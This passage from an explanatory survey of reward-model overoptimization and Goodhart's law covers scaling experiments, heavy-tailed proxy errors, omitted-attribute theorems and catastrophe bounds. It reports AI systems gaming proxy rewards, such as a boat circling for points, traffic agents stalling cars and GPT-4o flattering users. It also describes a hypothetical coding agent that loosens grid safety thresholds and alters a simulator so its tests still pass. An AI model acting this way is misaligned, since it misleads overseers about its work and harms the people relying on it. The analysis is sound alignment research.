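Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the limit. Their proxy assigns each answer its average true reward given the comparisons, so an answer about which little is known scores close to the mean. Proxy reward then equals true reward on average for every policy, so the gain levels off under further optimization and never declines. The theory therefore explains why limited data caps the gain, but the fall after the peak must come from proxies that are less well calibrated.

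To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A fixed language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

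For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The first two figures are so close that this proxy gives little evidence for the square root. The larger proxies give stronger evidence, because statistical tests on them favoured √(log M) over all three alternatives. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with tilting, and when they added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

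If data is what limits the gain, the formula implies very slow progress. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the attainable gain by

√(log 300,000 / log 3,000) = √(12.6 / 8.0) ≈ 1.26

With 100 times as much data, the gain in true reward is about a quarter larger, and the KL divergence worth allowing rises only from about 8.0 to 12.6 nats. Doubling the gain would take about 81 trillion comparisons (3,000 to the fourth power). These figures ignore p and the constant term in the fitted lines, so the actual percentages could differ. The experiment also used no human labels and trained no policies, and gold scores for individual prompts were not normally distributed, although the theory assumes they are.

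The theorem applies to comparisons that the designer picks without knowing anything about the rewards. Designers often do better by optimizing for a while, collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, and retraining the proxy. If each round followed the reinforcement learning law with the same constants, and the distances added up, true performance after k rounds would peak k times as far from the initial policy and k times as high. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* proposes these assumptions without testing them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran such rounds with a gold reward model and found that overoptimization shrank, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

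### The same curve with other kinds of feedback

Direct alignment methods train a policy on comparisons without building a separate reward model. They rely on the tilting formula, under which any policy μ is the best response to some reward. Solving the formula for that reward gives (1/β) × log(μ(x)/π(x)) plus a constant, where π is the base policy and β is the optimization pressure. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), adjusts the policy until this implied reward predicts the recorded choices.

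Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 judged how often their summaries beat human-written ones. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a loose limit on divergence peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement learning law of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the rise and fall in performance more strongly than they support either formula.

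Performance declined less in larger models. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO declined little or not at all. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding that policy size hardly matters, because in direct alignment the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model.

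Rafailov and colleagues trace the failure to the kind of ambiguity that the Lavaland examples showed. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the base policy is equally likely to give A or B. Two labellers compare A with B and disagree. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B fits these data perfectly. So does a policy that gives A and B 1% of the time each and C the other 98%, although nobody has compared C with anything.

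Newer sources of reward produce the same curve. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer, and tested them on questions unlike those in training. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

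*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges of creative writing. Each judge compared two new stories from the policy, and DPO trained the policy on the verdicts. A separate gold judge rated the results on an Elo scale. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the final one about 85% of the time. With an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, the policy's final rating was 542.

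Their most relevant result for a designer is that the more accurate judges usually produced policies with lower peaks. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out stories at every size tested, but judges that gave only a verdict produced policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two groups were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal held-out error resist optimization equally well. The newer result is a reason not to rely on that evidence, and so is Rafailov and colleagues' finding that, among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implied reward had no clear relation to the win rate.

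### A geometric explanation

True reward can also fall in small, fully known environments, where no neural network has to score unfamiliar text. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this with geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. These points form a solid with flat sides, and its corners are deterministic policies. Because expected reward is linear in these frequencies, every reward function corresponds to a direction in this space. The angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree.

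In a simplified example with only two coordinates, a cleaning robot can divide up to 8 hours a night between mopping and sweeping. The true reward is 2 points for an hour of mopping and 1 point for an hour of sweeping, but the proxy swaps these values. The angle between the two rewards is 37°.

| Stage | Hours mopping | Hours sweeping | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
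| Reaches the 8-hour limit | 3 | 5 | 13 | 11 |
| End of optimization | 0 | 8 | 16 | 8 |

The fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to add two hours of sweeping for every hour of mopping. While the robot has time to spare, this raises the true reward too. Once it reaches the 8-hour limit, it can sweep more only by mopping less, so the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. The proxy's error in valuing the two tasks was the same throughout, but it lowered the true reward only once the robot had to trade one task for the other.

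In a larger problem, the path hits many such limits and changes direction at each one. True performance is less likely to decline when the angle between the proxy and true rewards is small. A decline is more likely late in optimization, when the path gains less proxy reward per unit of distance.

The researchers tested how often the true reward declines as optimization gets stronger in gridworlds, branching trees and randomly generated environments. It rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. They made the proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in various proportions, and the percentage depends on that method, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

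The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90°. Let L be the proxy reward gained per unit of distance when moving straight in the proxy's direction. A step at angle φ gains L × cos φ, so the designer should stop when the gain per unit of distance drops below

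L × sin θ

For the cleaning robot, L is √5, or 2.24, and θ is 37°, so the threshold is 1.34. The gain is 2.24 until the robot reaches the time limit and 0.71 from then on. The rule therefore stops it at 3 hours of mopping and 5 of sweeping, exactly where the true reward peaks.

In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ, including ones that would have kept rising. If mopping were truly worth 1 point and sweeping 3, stopping at the limit would leave the robot with 18 points when it could have had 24.

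The rule also fails if the designer's value for θ is too low. Someone who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 15° would use a threshold of 0.58, and the robot would end up sweeping all night. Ordinary data probably can't establish a safe value. In Lavaland, for example, routes on the training map couldn't bound the angle on the test map, which has lava. A designer who can get expert judgements of the true reward in the new environment can estimate the angle better.

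### How far can we trust these curves?

KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, and that the two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score. Some divergence is unrelated to reward. For example, training a chatbot to begin every answer with "Certainly" can produce as much divergence as training the cleaning robot to hide its mess every evening. A limit of 10 nats may therefore be strict for one method and loose for another. The measure works better within a single method, where Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold scores as stopping early.

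A more basic problem is that the gold score usually comes from another model. In the riddle about holes and water, the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would call a mistake. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't show how reliable it was on stories from a heavily optimized policy. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, an answer that exploits it will score well on both, and the measured decline will be too small. The experiments also leave out any gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The shape of the curve is probably more trustworthy than the location of its peak, since the same shape has appeared with several kinds of judge.

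True reward does not always decline as optimization gets stronger. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for its curve under best-of-n and similar methods. True reward may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The paper also states a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. This is too general, because the best-of-n curve can turn twice if true reward rises, falls and rises again from the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top. The result holds when true reward changes direction at most once along the ranking.

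When true performance has only one peak as n increases, a designer can find the best n from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores, and Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for this. The sample has to include enough of the outputs with the highest proxy scores, because a large n selects those.

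## When is the result catastrophic and when only disappointing?

When true reward stops keeping up with proxy reward, the result can range from a smaller gain than the designer expected to a large loss. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends heavily on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. The outcome also depends on what the agent must sacrifice to gain proxy reward and on how much the agent can do.

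### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a measure breaks its link with the goal.

**Regressional Goodhart** occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not the best.

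**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches cases where the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may have been too simple, like the straight-line reward model that kept rewarding longer answers. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's range and the gauge starts to read too low.

**Causal Goodhart** occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, a teacher can raise students' grades by altering them, but the students learn nothing from it. Gao and colleagues describe a version for reward models. If informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces longer answers that are no better.

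**Adversarial Goodhart** requires another agent with goals of its own. In a story about colonial India, the British offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Embedded Agency* describes the regressional kind as probably the easiest to beat and the extremal kind as harder to anticipate, because it involves extrapolation. A short calculation supports the claim about the regressional kind.

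### Ordinary noise

As the previous section explained, if the proxy reward f is the true reward h plus an independent error e, and both are normally distributed and average zero, a fixed share k of every gain in proxy reward is real. To derive k, we choose it so that h − k × f is uncorrelated with f. The covariance of h with f is Var(h), because the error is independent of h, and the variance of f is Var(h) + Var(e). So

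k = Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e))

For normal variables like these, uncorrelated means independent, so h − k × f averages zero at every value of f. Outputs with a proxy reward of x therefore have an average true reward of k × x.

If the error has twice the standard deviation of the true reward, k is 1/5. An output with a proxy reward of 10 then has a true reward of 2 on average, and one with a proxy reward of 20 has a true reward of 4 on average. Multiplying every score by k would correct the designer's expectations without changing which output ranks first.

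*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this situation benign. It notes that the correlation between proxy and true reward goes to zero among the highest-scoring outputs, while the average true reward keeps rising. With equal variances, the correlation is 0.71 over all outputs but only about 0.14 among those with a proxy reward above 10. A designer who examined only the top outputs might conclude that the proxy had stopped working, even though harder selection would still increase the average true reward.

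Majka and El-Mhamdi also allow the error to depend on the true reward. If their covariance is c, the true reward gained per point of proxy reward becomes

(Var(h) + c) / (Var(h) + Var(e) + 2c)

This ratio can be negative. If true reward has variance 1, the proxy's error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward comes with a quarter of a point less true reward. But the numerator is also the covariance between proxy and true reward on ordinary outputs, so this proxy would rank ordinary outputs backwards too, and the designer would notice. If everything is normally distributed, a proxy that is useful on ordinary data stays useful under any amount of selection, so the normal model rules out, by assumption, a proxy that passes the designer's checks and fails later.

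### Rare, enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while a distribution whose chance of exceeding t falls like 1/t² is heavy-tailed.

The table below compares two invented proxies. True reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the designer keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a cutoff. The first proxy adds independent normal error, also with a standard deviation of 1, to the true reward of every output. The second equals the true reward on 99% of outputs. On the other 1%, chosen at random, it adds an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1.

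| Cutoff on proxy reward | Average true reward with normal error | Average true reward with rare heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The second proxy looks far better on a random sample and is better under mild selection, but it becomes almost worthless under strong selection. With normal error, the most likely way to score 10 is to have about 5 points of true reward and 5 of error, because an extreme value of either is very unlikely. With heavy-tailed error, the most likely way is to have an error of about 10 on an output with ordinary true reward.

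*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result: when the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward returns to what it was with no selection as the cutoff rises. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves nothing. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an earlier post by two of the same researchers, notes that selection can't make the average worse than random as long as the error is independent.

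### Unlimited proxy reward for almost no divergence

The main result of Kwa and colleagues applies when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. For any target proxy reward, however high, and any limit on KL divergence from the base policy, however small, some policy reaches the target within the limit.

1. Pick a high threshold t.
2. Raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to c/t, for some constant c, and scale down the probability of all other outputs to compensate.

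The outputs above the threshold score at least t and now occur with probability c/t, so they contribute at least c to the average. If q is their original probability, the KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log((c/t)/q)

Suppose that the proxy reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t under the base policy | Probability under the new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence in nats |
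|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 15 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.03 |

Making an event of probability q certain requires a KL divergence of −log q nats from the original policy. If the event is an error above t and the error is heavy-tailed, this divergence grows more slowly than t. The new policy incurs only about c/t of it, so its divergence falls towards zero as t grows. If the error is normal with a standard deviation of 1, making the event certain requires about t²/2 nats, so the new policy's divergence rises with t.

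If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy so close to the base policy can't raise it much. This part of the argument doesn't require independence, and it also applies to language models, because a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any distribution over complete answers.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them, because training can reinforce only behavior that it samples. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on training dynamics and that other policies also score well.

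### Light tails and independent error

With light-tailed, independent error, Kwa and colleagues state that true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens, provided the true reward itself has no upper limit. Their written proof appears to assume its conclusion, but the tilting formula supplies a short one. Its factor e^(βf) splits into e^(βh) × e^(βe). If h and e are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of h. The policy therefore earns exactly as much true reward as if the designer had optimized the true reward directly at the same β. (The tails must be thinner than every exponential, because otherwise no best policy exists once β is large enough.)

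Such error still increases the divergence needed for a given gain in true reward. With variances of 1 for the true reward and 4 for the error, optimization at β = 2 raises true reward by 2 points with or without the error, but the KL divergence is 10 nats with the error and 2 without it.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores for the Llama text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for the random tokens were ambiguous.

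Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best one scored only about 2 points above typical text, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points in average reward.

The evidence is therefore consistent with light tails in these two models. But there are more than 10^2,000 possible sequences, so the models may still overrate some outputs that neither sampling nor this search found. The tests also measured total scores rather than errors, because nobody knows the true reward of these texts. A light-tailed total makes a light-tailed error likely but doesn't prove it.

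Kwa and colleagues observe that light-tailed error would prevent overoptimization if the error were also independent of the true reward. Gao and colleagues nevertheless measured overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that the error depends on the true reward.

The paper also shows that a weaker condition, a light-tailed proxy that is right on average at every level of true reward, isn't enough. Suppose true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy is exact except that outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score is then far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre output than from a large true reward, so true reward levels off as selection gets stronger. The paper gives a limit of 0, but the limit is about 1 because selection favours the best of the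 mediocre outputs. If the noise instead affected outputs with a true reward between −3 and −2, strong selection would lead to a true reward of about −2, even though the proxy would still be right on average.

Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make the effect of heavy tails worse. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, the error tends to be large when the true reward is small. The true reward can't fall below 0 and averages 1 before selection. With one choice of parameters, it averages about 0.001 among outputs that score above 30. This is the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimization drives the goal to its minimum.

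*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* suggests that the error in evaluating a plan may in practice depend on the plan's true value, because more ambitious plans have larger effects and are also harder to evaluate. Some good plans may be easier to evaluate, though, such as formal proofs that a computer can check.

Capping the proxy reward removes any heavy upper tail, but it doesn't guarantee a good result. In the earlier model of rare bad outputs, no output scored above 1, yet bad outputs still made up 96% of the policy's outputs at β = 10. Capping can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its reward left them out.

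### Goods that the proxy leaves out

A high proxy reward can mislead because it might come from error, as discussed so far, or because the agent got it by sacrificing something that the proxy doesn't measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a world with several attributes that a person values. More of any attribute is better, but every attribute uses up a shared resource. The proxy measures some attributes and omits at least one.

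Their example is a content recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True reward is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The path below is invented and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
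|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy values revenue and engagement correctly throughout, and at first it even directs the system towards what the community lacks. But it gives the system no reason to stop, and true reward ends lower than it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum there. If one were higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resource for something the proxy measures, so optimization wouldn't have finished.

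The size of the loss depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In the table their minimum is zero, and the loss is modest. A second theorem shows that if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, the loss can be arbitrarily large exactly when, for every level of true reward, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

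For example, suppose two goods share a fixed budget. If each is always worth 1 point per unit, shifting the entire budget to one of them loses nothing, and the condition fails. If an amount s of either good is instead worth −e^(−s), each extra unit matters less than the last. Starting from 0 of each, the true reward is −2. Moving 5 units from the omitted good to the measured one lowers it to about −148, and moving 10 units lowers it to about −22,000. Catastrophe in this model therefore requires diminishing returns, or something similar, and an omitted good that can become very scarce.

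The model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* seems to allow some pure efficiency gains, such as sleeping in a bed instead of on the floor, though a commenter objected that it rules them out. The world may start with unused resources, in which case everything can improve at once. The theorem concerns what happens after those gains run out. A more serious limitation is the model's assumption that lowering one attribute always lets others increase, when real goods often support each other. For example, if unhappy users leave the platform, the system can't earn advertising revenue by driving well-being to its minimum, so the decline stops earlier.

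### A structural argument from five axioms

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion with a model from economics, in which workers shift effort towards whatever their employer measures. They intend their axioms to be ones that no alignment researcher would deny:

1. Quality has at least two dimensions.
2. The evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality does.
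3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has a finite budget of effort.
5. As an agent gains tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

In their model, training gives an agent a mixture of the evaluator's weight for each dimension, r, and the designer's weight, w, which is the dimension's true value. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much of the agent's behaviour comes from the evaluation. The agent acts as if a measured dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had weight (1 − λ)w. They conclude from the first four axioms that the agent never gives an unmeasured dimension more than its ideal share of effort, and usually gives it less.

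Suppose two dimensions are equally valuable, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the agent has 100 units of effort. The ideal split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If the evaluation measures one dimension at its true value and λ is 0.5, the agent splits its effort 80 and 20, for a total of 13.4. Even an agent with no concern for the unmeasured dimension would reach 10. The theorem compares the agent's allocation with the best possible one, and a result can fall short of that ideal without being catastrophic. With a larger budget and the same λ, both dimensions would improve.

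The axioms about quality, responsiveness and finite effort are reasonable, but the one about evaluation is weaker than the theorem requires. The designer's true reward is itself a single number that summarizes many dimensions, so an evaluation could have one dimension and cause no distortion. The proof relies on a further assumption in the model, that some dimensions get no weight in the evaluation. This is often true in practice, but it doesn't follow from the evaluation being finite.

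The axiom about tools leads to a second result. If a fifth of all pairs of tools interact, 10 tools produce at least 19 quality dimensions and 100 tools produce at least 1,090. An evaluation that covers one dimension per tool would cover at most 53% of them with 10 tools and 9% with 100. This is a good reason to expect gaps in the evaluation of agents with many tools. But the count weights every dimension equally, and the loss might stay small if most interactions matter little. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent will start to degrade the evaluation itself.

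### A theorem about catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must specify to make a very capable agent safe. They study consequentialist rewards, which depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them. Such a reward lets a designer ask for a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one. In their model, the agent knows its environment completely and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

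They define catastrophe with two baselines.

- **Contemporary value** is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true reward from a fully capable agent that optimizes a reward function containing no information about what the designer wants. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognize.

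Marklund and colleagues argue that the primordial value is typically near zero and far below the contemporary value. They place a safety threshold T between the two and call performance below it catastrophic. The lower limit for T, called B here, is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that value averages. Catastrophe therefore means doing much worse than if the agent had never acted competently, but not necessarily reaching the worst possible outcome.

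The theorem concerns the mutual information between proxy and true reward, which is the number of bits that the proxy contains about what the designer wants. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the chance that an agent aiming for this outcome could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. To reach the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [T × log(T/B) + (1 − T) × log((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

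bits, with logarithms in base 2. If T is 0.5 and B is 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, and with one in a billion, 2.3 billion, or about 290 megabytes. For comparison, ranking nine answers supplies at most 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts contained at most about 610,000.

A simple case explains the factor 1/p. Suppose that all outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, and that only one group is attainable. The designer has to specify the reward before learning which. The agent will pick the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group, so the top-ranked outcome has to be safe in a large share of the groups. If only 1% of outcomes are safe, making the top-ranked one safe half the time takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group. Because the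 true rewards of different outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with the others, and the total is at least 2.3 million bits.

The general proof is similar. It first replaces the proxy with the best estimate of true reward that can be made from it, which adds no information and never lowers performance. Because the agent can bring about any particular outcome with probability at most p, its performance can't exceed the average true reward of roughly the top 1/p outcomes in the proxy's ranking. Raising that average above the average for random outcomes takes at least the stated number of bits for each of those top outcomes.

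### Why limited capability is safe in this model

An agent that knows little about its environment can't steer towards an extreme outcome, good or bad, so things stay about as good as they are now. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. If the agent made random edits, they would hardly ever pass review. A highly capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

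A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that a moderate amount of optimization can do better than none. For any number of bits above zero, some proxy with no more than that many bits beats the contemporary value at some level of optimization pressure. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding independent noise to a tiny multiple of the true reward. As pressure increases from zero, the true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the starting policies vary in true value, so a little pressure helps if they vary at all.

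The theorem guarantees this for some proxy, but not necessarily the designer's. For example, optimizing a proxy made by adding noise to the negative of the true reward would do harm from the first step. The theorem also doesn't determine where to stop optimizing.

### How much do the assumptions matter?

The most questionable assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, we would learn nothing from one terrible outcome about another that differs from it by a single pixel. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version of their result, in which outcomes form known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound is the same, except that p becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

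They argue that grouping similar outcomes barely helps, because such outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments, so a group is no more attainable than any one of its members. This is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes, but less so for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt". If an agent could reach some outcome in this group in half of all environments, p would be at least one half, and the theorem would require no more than about 5 bits. The bound could therefore be astronomical or trivial, depending on whether human values divide outcomes into a vast number of narrow groups or a few broad ones, which the theorem doesn't settle.

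Their estimate for the coding agent is also hard to accept as it stands. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list would need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket in the formula measures the information needed to pick out any one safe outcome, which is less than 7 bits if 1% of outcomes are safe. It reaches terabytes only if almost every conceivable outcome is worthless. That may be true of random sequences of observations, but a few simple rules could exclude most of those, and the theorem's assumption of independence does not allow for such rules.

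Another difficulty is that any pretrained knowledge a reward model has of what people want counts towards the required bits, so a requirement of a few billion looks much easier to meet. The theorem also assumes that the set of attainable outcomes carries no information about the true reward, but the real world contains hospitals, laws and other evidence of human preferences. Marklund and colleagues don't address pretrained knowledge directly. They come closest when they suggest that an agent could avoid the problem if it kept learning about the designer's wishes, partly from its environment. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from modern industrial pipelines is therefore stronger than their assumptions support.

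The theorem also concerns an agent that explicitly maximizes a fixed reward. Companies often train a system for a limited time and then freeze it. Marklund and colleagues say that such a system isn't explicitly optimizing anything after deployment, and they leave open when it would behave as if it were.

Finally, most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and designers could usually fix them by changing the reward. Marklund and colleagues accept this, but reply that designers can patch each failure only after finding it, because there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. They add that catastrophe in their model requires far more capability than the agents in those cases had. The reply is consistent, but it means we should expect weak agents to be harmless whether or not the theorem's assumptions hold. We could test those assumptions only by observing much more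 capable agents.

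## Where have rewards that looked right in training failed?

The real failures that best support the argument meet three conditions: the reward matched the designers' intent wherever they checked it, something then led the agent into situations they hadn't checked, and someone measured how much worse it did by the designers' intent. Few cases meet all three, and in several of the best-known ones the reward was wrong from the start.

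### A boat that never finished the race

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, using the game's score as the reward. The researchers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

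This reward was wrong from the start, because it didn't depend on finishing the race. It looked right because people usually try to win and hit targets on the way, so in human play a high score presumably went with a good race. Clark and Amodei say they assumed this connection, and they don't describe testing it. The agent failed completely by the intended standard. Anyone who watched it play could see the problem within seconds, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought it better than a person.

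### Sudden drops as agents became more capable

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately produced failures to find out when they appear. They wrote nine faulty proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to a pandemic, giving insulin to diabetic patients and playing the Atari game Riverraid.

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" distinguishes three kinds of error in proxy rewards. A misweighted proxy includes the right goals but weights them wrongly, for example by counting illness too lightly in a pandemic. A proxy with an ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one, such as the average speed of cars for the average commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures too small an area or too short a period, such as traffic only near the point where two roads merge.

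The researchers then trained agents on these proxies, varying the agents' capability by changing the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of actions and the accuracy of observations. For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly at some level of capability because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

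In one traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars where a ramp joins a highway, and the proxy is average speed. Larger networks learned to keep their own cars still so that the human drivers on the highway never had to slow down. Suppose ten cars have to travel 3 kilometres. If the car on the ramp merges, all ten drive at 20 metres per second and arrive in 150 seconds. If it waits for an hour, the other nine drive at 30 metres per second and arrive in 100 seconds, and it then makes the trip in 100 seconds too. Waiting raises the average speed of the ten cars from 20 to 27 metres per second while the other nine are driving, but it increases the average commute, including the wait, from 150 to 460 seconds.

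Pan and colleagues designed all nine proxies to be wrong. But a designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to suspect the traffic proxy, and extrapolating from the smaller networks' results would not have predicted the drop. The experiments support the earlier argument that testing a weak agent gives little evidence about a strong one. They don't show how often real rewards fail this way, because Pan and colleagues chose the errors themselves, and for four of the proxies they did not see true reward fall as capability grew.

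### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available to hundreds of millions of people through ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. The updated model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what happened in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025).

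The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In Pan and colleagues' terms, this was probably a misweighting.

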